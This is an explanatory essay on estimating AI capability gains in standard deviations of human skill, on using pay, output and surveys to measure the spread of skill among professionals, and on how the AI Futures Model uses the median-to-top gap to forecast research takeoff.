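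On the 15-problem AIME, o1-preview averaged 6.7 and o1 averaged 11.1. MAA's *2010 AIME I* (2010) gives official results for 3,618 human entrants on an earlier exam. Their scores had an SD of about 3.1 points, so the 4.4-point gain equals about 1.4 SDs. Among those entrants, o1-preview would have been near the 80th percentile and o1 between the 96th and 97th. Converting these percentiles to SDs on a normal curve gives a smaller gain of about 1.0 SD. The two estimates differ because the human scores bunch up at the low end, with half the entrants scoring three or less. Entrants in recent years have done better, so the 2010 spread is only a rough guide to where the models stood in 2024.

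Gains in Go seem to have been much faster. AlphaGo Zero learned by playing against itself, and *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* (Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues) plots its rating against training time. From that curve, Greenblatt judges that the program went from about the level of the 1,000th best human to slightly above the best between hours 15 and 40. Assuming 100,000 to 1 million players, he counts this as a gain of 1.9 SDs for less than three times the compute. Taken at face value, that is more than 4 SDs per tenfold increase in compute.

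Greenblatt lowers the figure to between 2 and 4 SD per tenfold increase in compute because it comes from a single training run. A fair comparison would require training a separate program for each compute budget, with a network size and training schedule suited to that budget. A later AlphaGo Zero with a larger network seemingly took more compute to reach the same levels. Part of the program's strength came from searching ahead during play. Silver and colleagues rated the finished program at 5,185 Elo with search and 3,055 without it. Greenblatt suspects that without search the gain would be closer to 1 SD per tenfold increase.

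Greenblatt's highest estimates come from data on human brains. Like Grace's calculation for chess, they extend the weak correlation between brain size and IQ far beyond the size of any real human brain. An SD of brain size is about 12% of volume, so a tenfold increase is 20 SDs. If each of those adds 0.3 SDs of IQ, the total gain is 6 SDs. This gain halves if a tenfold increase in training compute is split evenly between a bigger network and more data, since the network then grows only about threefold. Greenblatt gives this comparison little weight, partly because ageing and harmful mutations may reduce both brain size and IQ, but it raises his best guess somewhat.

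| Evidence | SDs per tenfold increase in compute |
|---|---|
| Seven exams, GPT-3.5 to GPT-4 | 0.7 to 1.0 |
| Codeforces, o1-preview to o1 | 0.9 |
| Codeforces, o1 to o3 | 1.65 |
| AIME, o1-preview to o1 | 1.0 to 1.4 |
| AlphaGo Zero | 2 to 4 |
| Human brain size | 2 to 6 |

Other writers' estimates are also high. *Intelligence scales as the logarithm of compute and data* equates about two tenfold increases in effective compute with the range from 3 SDs below average IQ to 3 SDs above it, or 3 SDs per tenfold increase. *Rapid capability gain around supergenius level seems probable* suggests, more tentatively, that doubling training compute is a larger change than moving a person from 5.4 to 6.4 SDs above average. That would imply more than 1 SD per doubling, or more than 3.3 per tenfold increase, whereas Greenblatt's figure implies less than 0.4 SDs per doubling.

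### How much compute each model used

For the reasoning models, the percentiles are precise but the compute figures are uncertain. OpenAI said that o3 used ten times as much compute as o1, and Greenblatt thinks a similar ratio between o1-preview and o1 is plausible. But Epoch AI's *How far can reasoning models scale* treats the increase from o1 to o3 as growth in reasoning training, the later stage in which a model practises on hard problems and gets feedback. If that stage made up a tenth of o1's total compute, multiplying it by ten would less than double the total, and o3's gain would come to nearly 6 SDs per tenfold increase in total compute. Reasoning training probably drives most of the improvement on contest problems, so counting it alone is defensible, but the result may not carry over to work that depends more on general knowledge.

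Improvements in method raise a further problem. By the same conversion, o1 was about 2.5 SDs above GPT-4o on Codeforces. Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models* attributes o1's gains on mathematics and science tests to a new training method rather than a lot more compute. Effective compute is supposed to count such a method as the extra scale that would have achieved the same result. But calculating that amount requires already knowing how much extra scale improves performance, which is what the conversion is meant to estimate.

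Some gains need no extra training. OpenAI raised its programming version of o1 from the 93rd percentile on Codeforces to the 98th by generating many candidate programs and choosing among them more cleverly. This is a gain of 0.6 SDs, half of what Greenblatt expects from a tenfold increase in effective compute.

### Is skill normally distributed?

Converting a percentile into SDs assumes that skill follows a normal distribution. Codeforces ratings provide a check because they come from contest results and don't depend on that assumption. If they were normally distributed, an SD would equal the same number of rating points at every skill level. Instead, it equals about 290 points between GPT-4o and o1-preview, 450 between o1-preview and o1, and 640 between o1 and o3. The human ratings therefore have a longer upper tail than a normal distribution. o3's gain over o1 was 2.5 times o1's gain over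 o1-preview in rating points, but 1.8 times in SDs.

Output at work often seems to fit a normal curve even less well. O'Boyle and Aguinis (2012), in *The Best and the Rest*, examined 633,263 researchers, entertainers, politicians and athletes. They found that a power law, in which extreme performers are far more common, generally fitted better than a normal curve. For researchers, measured by papers in leading journals, it fitted better in all 54 fields. They excluded supervisors' ratings because employers often tell supervisors to follow a bell curve, or themselves adjust the scores afterwards to fit one.

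Beck, Beatty and Sackett (2014) replied in *On the Distribution of Job Performance* that the extreme departures from normality may come from the measures used. The research data are open to this objection because they exclude everyone without a paper in a leading journal, and a count that starts at one can hardly form a symmetrical bell curve.

Even if output follows a power law, ability could be normal, with output rising steeply as ability increases. Gaining one SD would then raise output by very different amounts at different levels. If a tenfold better rank always means about three times the output, going from the median to 1 SD above it would raise output by about 80%, while going from 4 SDs to 5 would raise it more than tenfold. Under the same power law, Greenblatt's 20-fold gain in rank would always multiply output by about 4.5, but each successive gain of his 1.2 SDs would multiply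 it by more than the last. A forecaster who treats every SD as an equal step in usefulness would be making a further assumption that the exam percentiles can't support.

*General capability* (Lewis, 2026) argues that no measure of AI has equal steps the way degrees Celsius do. His example is the time horizon, the length of task, in human working time, that an AI can complete with a given reliability. If capability rose in proportion to time horizon, he notes, Claude Opus 4.6 would be a bigger advance over Opus 4.5 than Opus 4.5 was over everything before it. Standard deviations seem to have equal steps only because the conversion to them assumes a normal distribution.

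### Whose SD, and whose variation

An SD also depends on the group it describes. SAT candidates are school students, while the forecast concerns professional researchers, who differ less from one another in academic ability because universities and employers have selected them. If the spread among researchers were half as wide as among exam-takers, the same improvement in an AI would count as 2 SDs instead of 1. Greenblatt acknowledges that he mixes the two kinds of SD and that the number of SDs gained might depend on the size of the field, but he thinks neither matters much compared with the other sources of error. On the other hand, exam scores may overstate progress, since an AI can improve quickly at answering questions without improving as much at a job.

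People's abilities also tend to be more closely correlated than AI's are. GPT-4 without images was 1.75 SDs above the median on GRE Verbal, 0.1 above it on GRE Writing, and more than 1.6 below it on Codeforces. An average of those positions does not measure any particular skill. Greenblatt expects this unevenness to persist, so an AI that has just matched the top experts in a profession might already be far better than them at parts of the work.

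He is also unsure how much difference 6 SDs beyond the best human would make. The best researchers at an AI company achieve much more than the median ones, which suggests that extra ability still helps at the top of the human range. The benefit could nevertheless fall sharply just above that range, where there are no people to provide evidence. He calls the whole estimate speculative, and says that 1.2 SDs "sounds precise" when he means perhaps a bit more than 1, with huge error bars. He suggests an alternative method that leaves out compute and extrapolates from the time AI takes to go from the median to the top of the human range.

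## Pay and other proxies for the spread of human skill

Forecasters can use the time AI takes to go from the median to the top of a field only if they know how far apart those two levels are. Chess ratings measure this gap, but nobody rates surgeons, managers or AI researchers by wins and losses. Forecasters therefore infer the skill spread, meaning how much people in a field differ in ability, from pay, counts of papers or patents, the opinions of people in the field, or results when everyone does the same sample of work.

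These methods can produce very different estimates for the same people. Star AI researchers are paid more than ten times as much as ordinary researchers at the same kind of company, but researchers at such companies estimate that the best have only about three times the research taste of the median.

### From pay to skill

The argument for using pay as a proxy for skill is that employers compete for workers. An employer that pays a worker much less than they add to its revenue will lose them to a rival, and one that pays more will lose money. If the best analyst in a bank earns $300,000 and the median one $100,000, the best should therefore add about three times as much revenue. To conclude that the best analyst is three times as skilled, we also have to assume that revenue rises in proportion to skill, and in many fields it doesn't.

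Epoch AI's *The economics of superstar AI researchers* (2026) reports that star researchers at the leading AI companies earn over ten times as much as most of their colleagues, who earn around a million dollars a year. Pay in the essay ranges from about $50,000 for a postdoctoral researcher to more than $30 million for a star, a ratio of 600.

Epoch AI calls these ballpark estimates, and their quality varies. The postdoc figure draws on US National Science Foundation data. The figure for ordinary company researchers comes from Levels.fyi, a website that collects pay reports, and covers two grades at OpenAI. The figure for stars comes from news stories, which tend to cover the largest offers, so the top of the range has the weakest evidence.

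The essay also compares occupations, using data from the US Bureau of Labor Statistics. Truck drivers at the 90th percentile of pay earn 1.4 times the median for their occupation, while actors at the same percentile earn 4.2 times the median for theirs. The 90th percentile is about 1.3 SDs above the median, so if each SD multiplies pay by the same factor, that factor is about 1.3 for truck drivers and 3.1 for actors. These ratios leave out the top tenth of each occupation, including film stars, and Epoch AI guesses that the occupations would differ even more at the 99th percentile.

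An actor may perform for a few dozen people or for a hundred million, while a truck driver moves one load at a time, however good he is. Pay can therefore vary much more among actors than among truck drivers even if acting ability doesn't vary that much more than driving ability.

### The superstar effect

The economist Sherwin Rosen explained in 1981 how a small difference in ability can become a large difference in income. According to the Minneapolis Fed's *Perfectly competitive superstars*, he wanted to explain why first-rank performers earn far more than second-rank ones, even though most customers can hardly tell them apart. Standard theory did not account for this pattern.

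Rosen's explanation requires that one person's work can reach a large market, and that a larger quantity of lesser work is a poor substitute for it. A plumber can fix only one sink at a time, but any number of people can watch the same film. Sprinting illustrates the second condition, because a country could not have matched Usain Bolt by entering two slower runners. At the 2012 Olympics, Bolt finished the 100 metres 0.12 seconds ahead of the silver medallist, a lead of about 1%, and received far more than 1% extra in money and attention.

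Epoch AI estimates that Taylor Swift earned $60 million to $70 million from Spotify in 2025, while four other very famous acts earned roughly $5 million to $25 million each. Epoch AI multiplied each act's number of plays by a fixed $0.004, so the estimates measure popularity. A listener who only slightly prefers one singer may play her songs far more often than another's.

Economists disagree about whether both conditions are necessary. Perri (2014), in *Substitution and superstars*, argues that Rosen's formal model works even if customers would readily accept more of a lesser product instead. Total earnings still rise faster than talent, because more talented people produce more. For example, if a performance that is 10% better sells for 10% more, and the better performer also sells twice as many tickets, she earns 2.2 times as much. In Perri's own model, poor substitution instead explains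 why the wage rate rises faster and faster with talent. Total earnings can therefore exaggerate differences in skill even in fields where several average workers could replace one good one.

AI research meets both of Rosen's conditions. Suppose a company spends $10 billion a year on computing for research, and one researcher chooses experiments well enough to make that spending 1% more productive. The gain is worth $100 million a year, so the company could pay the researcher up to that much without losing money. If a colleague who doesn't bring that gain earns $1 million, the researcher could earn up to 100 times as much for making the company's research only 1% more productive. At a company with a $1 billion computing budget, the same skill would be worth $10 million a year.

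The researcher will get close to $100 million only if rivals with similar budgets are bidding and nobody cheaper can provide the same improvement. If five colleagues paid $1 million each could find the same improvement together, the company would have no reason to offer the researcher much more than $5 million.

Epoch AI gives an example in which hiring more people doesn't make up for lacking a star researcher. A company can run ten large experiments at a time. A star learns something useful from three of them, and a very good researcher from two. Hiring more very good researchers adds little because they all learn from the same two experiments. The star is only 1.5 times as productive by this count, but the company can't get the third result by hiring more of the others.

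Stars' pay also depends on how many stars there are. Epoch AI cites a model by Tom Cunningham and Manish Shetty in which researchers search independently for ideas, and each finds new ideas at a rate proportional to the number left to find. The value of one more researcher of a given quality then falls exponentially with the number already searching. If there were more stars, their pay could fall sharply even though each was as able as before.

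### Chief executives and a difference of 0.016%

In *Why Has CEO Pay Increased So Much?* (2008), Gabaix and Landier estimated how small the differences in talent behind a large pay gap could be among the chief executives of large American companies. In their main model, a more talented executive raises a company's value by a certain percentage, which is worth more dollars at a larger company. The largest company therefore outbids the others for the best executive, the next largest hires the next best, and so on.

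The difference in pay between one executive and the next in the ranking equals the difference in their talent multiplied by the size of the company and by C, which converts talent into a share of the company's value. That is, w′(n) = C × S(n) × T′(n), where w(n), S(n) and T(n) are pay, company size and talent at rank n. Adding these differences from the bottom of the ranking to the top gives the total pay gap. If the companies are worth tens or hundreds of billions of dollars, pay will rise steeply even if talent barely rises.

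Gabaix and Landier estimated that replacing the 250th-best chief executive with the best would raise the company's value by only 0.016%, yet the best earns over 500% more. In their calibration, pay is inversely proportional to the cube root of rank, so the best earns about 6.3 times as much as the 250th. A gain of 0.016% comes to $4 million at a company worth $25 billion and $80 million at one worth $500 billion, so the larger company can afford to pay tens of millions more for the better executive.

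The result is strong evidence that a large pay gap does not require a large gap in talent, but weaker evidence about how much executives actually differ. Gabaix and Landier inferred talent from pay and company size, assuming a competitive market. They compared only people near the top of their profession, so the estimate doesn't cover the median manager. They also measured talent by its effect on a company's value, most of which depends on products, staff and customers that were there before the executive arrived, so an executive might make far better decisions than a rival and still change that value very little.

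The model fits the history of pay fairly well. Between 1980 and 2003, the pay of American chief executives rose sixfold, and so did the market value of large companies. A later study, *CEO Pay and Firm Size*, found that by 2011 the average value of the 500 largest companies had risen by 425% since 1980, while two indices of executive pay had risen by 341% and 569%. If the model is right, the dollar gap in pay between the first and the 250th executive can grow sixfold without any change in their abilities. The ratio between their pay would stay the same unless the largest companies also pulled further ahead of the others.

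Critics of executive pay argue instead that entrenched managers take more than they are worth, partly through stock options that hide the cost from shareholders. Gabaix and Landier call this the "skimming" view. They reply that, taken literally, it would mean the average chief executive steals about 80% of his pay, which they find implausible. But they accept that skimming has almost certainly played some part, especially in the most extreme cases. They also show that if a few badly governed companies overpay, the others have to raise their offers to keep their executives. Pay would then be even less useful as a measure of talent.

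Custom can also hold pay down. Marginal Revolution's *Update on CEO pay* (2007) suggests that before 1970, social convention and perhaps the threat of legislation kept executives' pay well below what they added to their companies. A forecaster using pay to estimate the spread of managerial skill would have found a much narrower spread in 1960 than in 2000.

### What else changes pay

Other influences on pay also have little to do with skill at the work. The table shows whether each is likely to raise or lower an estimate of the skill spread.

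| Influence | How it affects pay | Effect on the estimated spread |
|---|---|---|
| Large markets and budgets | A small improvement applies to a very large sum | Too wide |
| Prizes for rank | First place brings in far more than second | Too wide |
| Trade secrets | Employers pay for what a person knows about a rival's work | Too wide |
| Management duties | Pay reflects the output of a whole team | Too wide, for technical skill |
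| Bargaining | Pay depends on rival offers as well as on work | Either |
| Employer and location | The same person can earn more somewhere else | Either |
| Pay scales and custom | Employers limit what the best people can earn | Too narrow |

Several of these affect AI researchers at once. The companies believe they are racing for a prize that could be worth trillions of dollars a year, so they may pay heavily for anything that slightly improves their chance of coming first. Epoch AI compares this with high-frequency traders, who spend huge sums to complete a trade slightly sooner. Top researchers also know the results of expensive experiments that rivals have not run. Someone who remembers why a $50 million experiment failed can save a new employer from repeating it, which an equally able researcher who worked elsewhere could not do. Many top researchers manage teams as well. Companies may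 also misjudge how much a researcher's quality matters.

Bargaining can make pay overstate or understate the spread of skill. If two researchers would each add $5 million a year to their company, but only one has a $4 million offer from a rival, their pay may differ fourfold with no difference in skill. But if there are only one or two employers, even outstanding workers may have to accept ordinary pay.

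The effect of the employer is unusually well documented for AI researchers. *Attention (And Money) Is All You Need* (Akcigit, Chikis and colleagues, 2026) linked publications to US Census records and followed the pay and output of 42,000 researchers over two decades. The next table gives earnings for the top 1% in 2015 dollars.

| Year | Top 1% in industry | Top 1% in academia | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
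| 2001 | $595,000 | $301,000 | 2.0 |
| 2021 | $1.94 million | $392,000 | 4.9 |

If pay measured skill, these figures would mean that the best industry researchers went from twice as good as the best academics to five times as good. Some able people left universities during those years, but that can hardly explain so much of the gap. Companies had more money to spend on AI, while university pay barely changed.

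Researchers who moved from academia to industry provide a better test because the same people can be compared before and after the move. When academics moved permanently to industry, their earnings rose by 63% compared with those of similar researchers who changed jobs within academia. They also published 65% fewer papers a year and obtained 530% more patents. Whether they seem to have become more or less productive therefore depends on the measure used. Companies choose whom to hire, so the movers are not a random sample of academics, but that doesn't explain why the three measures changed so differently for the same people.

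Pay also gives a distorted picture of skill in the lower half of a profession. Kokotajlo and Lifland (2025), in *Takeoff Forecast*, observe that salaries at AI companies differ much less between the lowest-paid researcher and the median than between the median and the highest-paid. They think part of this difference is real, because companies refuse to hire anyone below a certain standard. The hiring standard therefore sets the lower end of the range at these companies, and weaker researchers work elsewhere.

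### Counting output

Skill can also be estimated from how much people produce, which doesn't depend on the labour market. In 1957 the physicist William Shockley compared researchers within laboratories and, according to AI Impacts, found that the most productive often produced at least ten times as much as the least productive, who were the most numerous. AI Impacts mentions a similar tenfold claim about programmers, which people in the field dispute.

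These tenfold differences are easy to misread because they compare the best with the worst. Suppose each SD of skill multiplies a programmer's output by 1.6. The best of 100 programmers would then typically produce more than ten times as much as the worst, but only about 3.3 times as much as the median. In a group of 12, the best would typically produce less than five times as much as the worst. Two studies could therefore report very different ratios only because one tested more people. Shockley's figure may be closer than most to the gap between the median and the top. If the least productive researchers were the most numerous, the median researcher was probably not far above them.

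An SD depends much less on sample size. Hunter, Schmidt and Judiesch (1990) found that the SD of workers' output was about 19% of average output in simple jobs, 32% in moderately complex ones and 48% in complex ones. These figures exclude sales jobs, where the SD was larger. People therefore differ more in output when the work demands more thought, and AI forecasts are mostly about that kind of work.

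The gap between the median and top workers implied by that 48% depends on the shape of the distribution. If output follows a normal curve, a worker at the 99.9th percentile, about 3.1 SDs up, produces 2.5 times the median. If each SD instead multiplies output by the same factor, the ratio is about 4.1. Under the power laws that O'Boyle and Aguinis fitted to researchers and entertainers, the ratio could be even larger. Data on ordinary workers can't show which shape is right, because the three curves differ most at the extreme top, where there are few people to measure.

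Epoch AI notes that research draws on several skills, such as inventing algorithms, engineering and coordinating large numbers of chips. There is reason to expect the effects of these skills on output to multiply rather than add, because a weakness in one may reduce the value of the others. Someone who is 30% better than the median at each of five such skills would then produce 3.7 times as much as the median person, although no single test would show her to be exceptional.

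Counts of papers and patents also give minor and major results equal weight. Citation counts are one way to correct for this. *TastyBench*, a proposed test of research taste in language models, ranks papers by citation velocity, the rate at which they gain citations. But citations partly reflect attention. A paper can reach every researcher in its field at once, and readers may cite the best-known of several similar papers, so citation counts can exaggerate small differences in quality for much the same reason that music earnings do.

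### Asking researchers

Kokotajlo and Lifland wanted to estimate the spread of skill at frontier AI companies, where pay is distorted and most output is secret. Between November 2024 and March 2025 they surveyed eight friends who were current or former researchers or engineers at OpenAI and Google DeepMind. They asked how much faster research would go if everyone in the company were as good as its best people than if everyone were as good as its median. The median answer was 6.25 times. For research taste alone, leaving out engineering, it was 3.25 times. Before they saw the answers, Kokotajlo and Lifland had guessed 4 for the overall figure.

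The survey question is closer than pay to what a forecaster wants to know, but it concerns the progress of a whole company with a fixed amount of computing power, not the output of one researcher. If a shortage of computing power holds everyone back, a company whose researchers are each ten times as good might progress only six times as fast. A real company also already employs some top researchers, so Kokotajlo and Lifland estimate that raising everyone there to the top level would make research only 2.5 times as fast, the square root of the surveyed figure.

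The answers also describe an unusual group. Kokotajlo and Lifland think the median researcher at a leading AI company has at least three times the research taste of the median AI researcher worldwide, and possibly ten times. If so, the gap in taste between the worldwide median and the best would be between 10-fold and 33-fold, and applying the 3.25-fold figure to the whole profession would considerably understate its spread.

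Eight answers give only a rough estimate of the figure. Even if the eight respondents had been chosen at random, a range with about a 93% chance of containing the true median would run from the second-lowest answer to the second-highest. The people asking expected AI to accelerate its own development, and the respondents were their friends, who may have shared that outlook. The respondents also knew that some of their colleagues earned many times more than others, which could have influenced their sense of who was better. Kokotajlo and Lifland themselves cite differences in salary as one reason to believe that researchers vary widely. Surveys and pay are therefore not fully independent evidence, so agreement between them is weaker support than it seems.

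A later survey of 12 people, which Lifland has used to check the AI Futures Project's forecasting model, suggests that each SD adds roughly the same proportion to research taste. In an assumed group of 1,000 researchers, the gain per SD between the 90th percentile and the top was 1.01 times the gain per SD between the median and the top. In an assumed group of 100, it was 0.95 times. Lifland advises treating this result with great caution. It would justify assuming that each SD multiplies taste by the same factor within the human range, but people's opinions of one another can't show whether the pattern continues beyond the best person.

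Later estimates have stayed close to the first survey's figure for taste. Lifland raised his own from 3.7 to 4 in *Q2.5 2026 timelines update* (2026), and his two co-authors use 4 and 4.35. The three work together and read the same evidence, so their agreement lends the figure less support than three independent estimates would. The AI Futures Project says that only some of the values in its model are based on data and the rest are intuitive guesses.

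### Testing people on the same work

Lifland made that revision because of early results from a test of research taste. Such tests, in which everyone does the same task under the same conditions, are the most direct evidence of skill. Employers' budgets cannot affect the scores, and neither can a researcher's reputation if the markers do not know whose work it is.

Such tests are expensive, however, and the tasks have to be short. Epoch AI objects that the tasks in RE-Bench, METR's set of AI research tasks, are small and self-contained, whereas a real project may involve millions of lines of code, unclear goals and a great deal of coordination. The best researchers may owe much of their advantage to choosing problems that will still matter in two years, and a day-long task cannot measure that skill. Few of these researchers are likely to take part, and Jaffe and Sherburn's test had only about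 three experts per task, which is too few to measure the gap between the median researcher and the best.

### When pay is still useful

The figures above measure different things and compare different people, so forecasters should not treat them as interchangeable.

| Evidence | People compared | Ratio | What it measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truck drivers' pay | 90th percentile and median | 1.4 | Earnings where one person serves one customer |
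| Actors' pay | 90th percentile and median | 4.2 | Earnings where one person can reach millions |
| AI researchers' pay | Stars and most colleagues | Over 10 | What rival companies will bid |
| Executives' pay | Best and 250th-best | Over 6 | Talent multiplied by company size |
| Executives' effect on company value | Best and 250th-best | 1.00016 | Talent as the pay model infers it |
| Shockley's laboratories | Most and least productive | Often at least 10 | Research output |
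| Complex jobs | 99.9th percentile and median | 2.5 to 4.1 | Output, with an assumed distribution |
| Survey of AI researchers | Companies of all-best and all-median staff | 6.25 | Expected speed of a company's research |
| Same survey, taste only | Companies of all-best and all-median staff | 3.25 | The part due to choosing and interpreting experiments |

Pay is most trustworthy where it depends directly on output. If fruit pickers earn a fixed sum per box, one who earns 30% more than another has picked 30% more boxes. Pay is also a reasonable way to rank people who do the same job for the same employer in the same place, provided the employer does not simply reward years of service. Budgets and markets are then the same for everyone, so a higher salary probably means that the employer considers the person better. Pay can rank these people correctly even when it greatly exaggerates the differences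 in their skill.

In fields with strong superstar effects, a pay ratio works better as a rough upper limit on the skill ratio. The evidence on AI researchers fits this, since stars earn over ten times as much as most of their colleagues, while the survey gives a skill ratio of 3.25 to 6.25. The limit does not hold where employers restrict top salaries. If the best professor in a university department earns twice as much as the median one, the difference in ability may be far larger.

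Pay is also the right measure when the question is about money. A $30 million offer is good evidence that a company expects to gain at least that much from hiring someone, for whatever reason, but poor evidence of how much faster research would go if AI could do that person's job. Epoch AI points out that if a hundredfold gap in pay came from a hundredfold gap in quality, an AI that matched a top researcher might speed up research much more than one that matched an average researcher. If most of the gap is a superstar effect, the two AIs' effects on research might differ far less.

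Changes in pay are a particularly unreliable sign of changes in skill. Epoch AI expects the superstar effect in AI research to grow, because more people will use each system and because experienced researchers will direct large numbers of AI agents. Star researchers could then earn $100 million a year or more even if their lead in ability over their colleagues stayed the same.

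## Using the median-to-top gap to forecast progress beyond human level

Once AI overtakes the best people in a field, there are no human scores left to compare it with. Some forecasters therefore use the gap between the median and the best member of a profession as a unit, and estimate how many more of these gaps AI will cover. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research suggests this as an alternative to his estimates from effective compute. Suppose AI takes two years to go from the level of a median employee at an AI company to that of the company's best few researchers, at which point it can do all the company's AI research. If the next year brings as much progress as five ordinary years, AI will improve by a further 5/2, or 2.5, gaps.

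The five years of progress are Greenblatt's median guess for the first year after AI takes over AI research, while the two years per gap are only an example. To convert the result into standard deviations (SDs), he imagines a field of 2 million people in which the company's median employee is 1.5 SDs above the field's median and its best few researchers are 4.5 SDs above it. One gap is then 3 SDs, so 2.5 gaps are 7.5 SDs.

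That is close to the 7.2 SDs he gets from effective compute, but the agreement depends on the example's two-year crossing. A four-year crossing would have given 3.75 SDs.

The method doesn't require a figure for compute, and it works with any measure that rises smoothly through the human range, such as how much progress a researcher makes with a given amount of compute. Greenblatt warns that employees may be an unnatural yardstick, because AI's skills may improve in ways very different from those that separate ordinary researchers from the best.

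### Removing acceleration from the crossing time

An AI as good as a median employee will probably already be speeding up research, so AI will cross part of the median-to-top gap faster than it otherwise would. The forecast of five years' progress is in ordinary years, meaning years at the pace before AI sped up research. The crossing time has to be in ordinary years too, or the forecaster will count the acceleration twice.

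In Greenblatt's example, AI reaches the median employee's level at the start of 2027 and automates all AI research at the start of 2028. If progress during 2027 is three times as fast as usual, crossing the gap takes three ordinary years' worth of progress. Five more ordinary years of progress then add 5/3, or about 1.7, gaps, which is 5 SDs. Dividing by the one calendar year instead would give five gaps, or 15 SDs.

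In general, the number of gaps is P/(aT), where P is the expected progress in ordinary years, T is the crossing time in calendar years and a is the average acceleration during the crossing. If the estimate of a is too high by some factor, the forecast is too low by the same factor, and vice versa. If progress in 2027 were only twice as fast as usual, the forecast would go back up to 2.5 gaps.

Greenblatt thinks this method may be the best way to forecast progress once AI has automated AI research, because forecasters will then know when AI crossed the gap. Until then, they have to assume the dates. If automation comes soon, the method also gives a reason to expect faster progress afterward, since an early date implies that AI was already improving quickly.

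### How the AI Futures Model uses the gap

The AI Futures Model, a simulation of AI research that the AI Futures Project released in December 2025, also uses the median-to-top gap. It replaced the model behind *AI 2027*, the group's April 2025 scenario, in which AI goes from automating all coding to superintelligence in about a year.

The simulation first estimates when AI will automate a company's coding, mainly from time horizons. It then follows AI's research taste until it equals that of the company's best researcher, a milestone called the superhuman AI researcher. Two later milestones use the median-to-top gap:

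- A superintelligent AI researcher is above the company's best researcher by twice the gap between that person and the company's median researcher.
- An artificial superintelligence is above the best humans by twice the gap between them and the median professional, at virtually all cognitive tasks.

Here, "median professional" means the person who would rank in the middle if everyone who took the SAT had trained for the job. Without this definition, the standard for superintelligence would depend on how large and selective each profession is.

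The model centres on taste because faster coding eventually stops helping. A company that can write any program instantly still has limited computing for experiments. In AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), a podcast interview, Lifland recalls that unlimited coding labour would speed up research about 15-fold in the model. Better taste doesn't reach a limit so early, because a researcher with five times the taste gets five times as much from the same computing.

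The model assumes that taste is lognormally distributed among people, so each SD multiplies it by the same factor. The median researcher has a taste of 1, and the researcher at the 99.9th percentile, 3.1 SDs higher, has a taste of 3.7, a figure that comes mostly from surveys. Each SD therefore multiplies taste by about 1.53. In the model, AI gains a fixed number of SDs on the same scale for every tenfold increase in effective compute, and it continues past the best person at nearly the same rate.

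### A rate of improvement from past crossings

When the AI Futures Project built the model, nobody had measured how fast AI's research taste improves. The project instead estimated the rate from historical data on how quickly AI had moved through the human range on a variety of metrics for other skills. These crossing times are therefore among the most important inputs to the model's forecast of what happens after AI matches the best researchers.

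The rate matters because better taste leads to better AI, which has better taste. Each tenfold increase in software efficiency multiplies AI's research taste by 10^M. To achieve the next tenfold increase, the company must multiply its accumulated research by 10^β, because it finds the easiest ideas first. If M is greater than β, taste grows faster than the difficulty of finding ideas, and progress accelerates even without more computing or better coding. The Project calls this a taste-only singularity.

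In the model's median case, M is about 0.25 and β about 0.32. A tenfold gain in efficiency improves taste 1.8-fold, and the next tenfold gain requires 2.1 times as much accumulated research. Each doubling of research speed therefore takes 2^(β/M − 1) ≈ 1.2 times as long as the one before, so taste alone does not produce an acceleration.

An M of 0.25 also implies that AI gains about 1.35 SDs of taste per tenfold increase in effective compute, close to Greenblatt's 1.2. At that rate, AI needs 2.3 tenfold increases to go from the level of the median researcher to that of the best. Greenblatt puts recent growth in effective compute at about 15-fold a year, so at that pace this would take about 23 months.

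The next table applies the same formula to other crossing times, keeping β, the human spread and the growth of effective compute unchanged.

| Time from median to best researcher | M | Length of each doubling compared with the last |
|---|---|---|
| 12 months | 0.48 | 21% shorter |
| 18 months | 0.32 | The same |
| 23 months (median case) | 0.25 | 20% longer |
| 3 years | 0.16 | Twice as long |
| 5 years | 0.10 | Five times as long |

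A crossing just five months shorter than in the median case would put the loop on the edge of acceleration. Language models took about a year to go from non-expert to expert on GPQA and at least two years to go from the median contestant to a perfect score at the International Mathematical Olympiad, so the choice of tests could easily determine whether the forecast shows acceleration. Crossings in chess and Go took decades when measured from beginner level, but programs spent much of that time below the median, and effective compute grew more slowly then.

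The width of the human range also matters. If AI's rate in SDs stays the same but the best researcher has 5.3 times the median researcher's taste instead of 3.7 times, M rises to equal β. The Project's estimates are all below 5.3, but they rest on small surveys and judgement.

### Two meanings of "twice the gap"

"Twice the gap" can mean very different things depending on the unit. If the best researcher's taste is 3.7 and the median's is 1, the gap in raw output is 2.7. Adding twice that to 3.7 gives 9.1, so a superintelligent AI researcher would have about nine times the median researcher's taste.

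The AI Futures Project measures the gap in standard deviations (SDs) instead. The best researcher is 3.1 SDs above the median, and the AI must be twice that gap, or 6.2 SDs, above the best researcher. That puts it 9.3 SDs above the median. Since every 3.1 SDs multiplies taste by 3.7, the AI's taste must be 3.7 × 3.7 × 3.7, or about 51, times the median researcher's.

| Unit of the gap | Taste needed, relative to the median | SDs above the median | Increase in effective compute after matching the best researcher |
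|---|---|---|---|
| Raw output | 9.1 | 5.2 | About 40-fold |
| SDs (the model's definition) | 51 | 9.3 | About 40,000-fold |

The last column uses the median case's rate of improvement. The choice of unit changes the compute required by a factor of about a thousand, or two and a half years of progress at 15-fold growth a year. Two forecasters who agree on everything else about AI could therefore disagree about when a superintelligent researcher will arrive because only one of them measures gaps as differences in output.

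The two-gap threshold for a superintelligent researcher also falls between Greenblatt's two results. AI would pass that level within a year if progress does not accelerate during the crossing (2.5 gaps), but would fall short if it accelerates threefold (1.7 gaps).

### The simulations and the 2026 forecasts

The AI Futures Project runs the model many times with different values for its uncertain inputs. In 38% of simulations, taste alone makes successive doublings faster. In 17%, they speed up at least as much as in the model behind *AI 2027*, where each doubling took about 0.7 times as long as the one before.

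The older model estimated how long human researchers alone would need to get from one milestone to the next, then divided that by how much AI would speed them up. It didn't use crossing times. As Lifland remembers it in the AXRP interview, one step might have taken people three years, or about seven months with AI making them five times as fast. He considers the estimate of human years the weakest part of that method because it is hard to know how to ask about it. The new model is less likely to predict an explosion, mainly because past crossings suggest that taste improves more slowly than the old model implied.

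Takeoff, the period from automated coding to superintelligence, can be short even without a taste-only singularity, because companies keep adding computing power and coding also improves. With Lifland's inputs, takeoff lasts less than a year in 26% of simulations and less than three years in 43%. He raises these to 30% and 60% in his own forecast, mostly because the model leaves out AI's effect on chip design, chip production and the wider economy. His median is two years, but he gives about a one-in-five chance that takeoff will last more than ten years.

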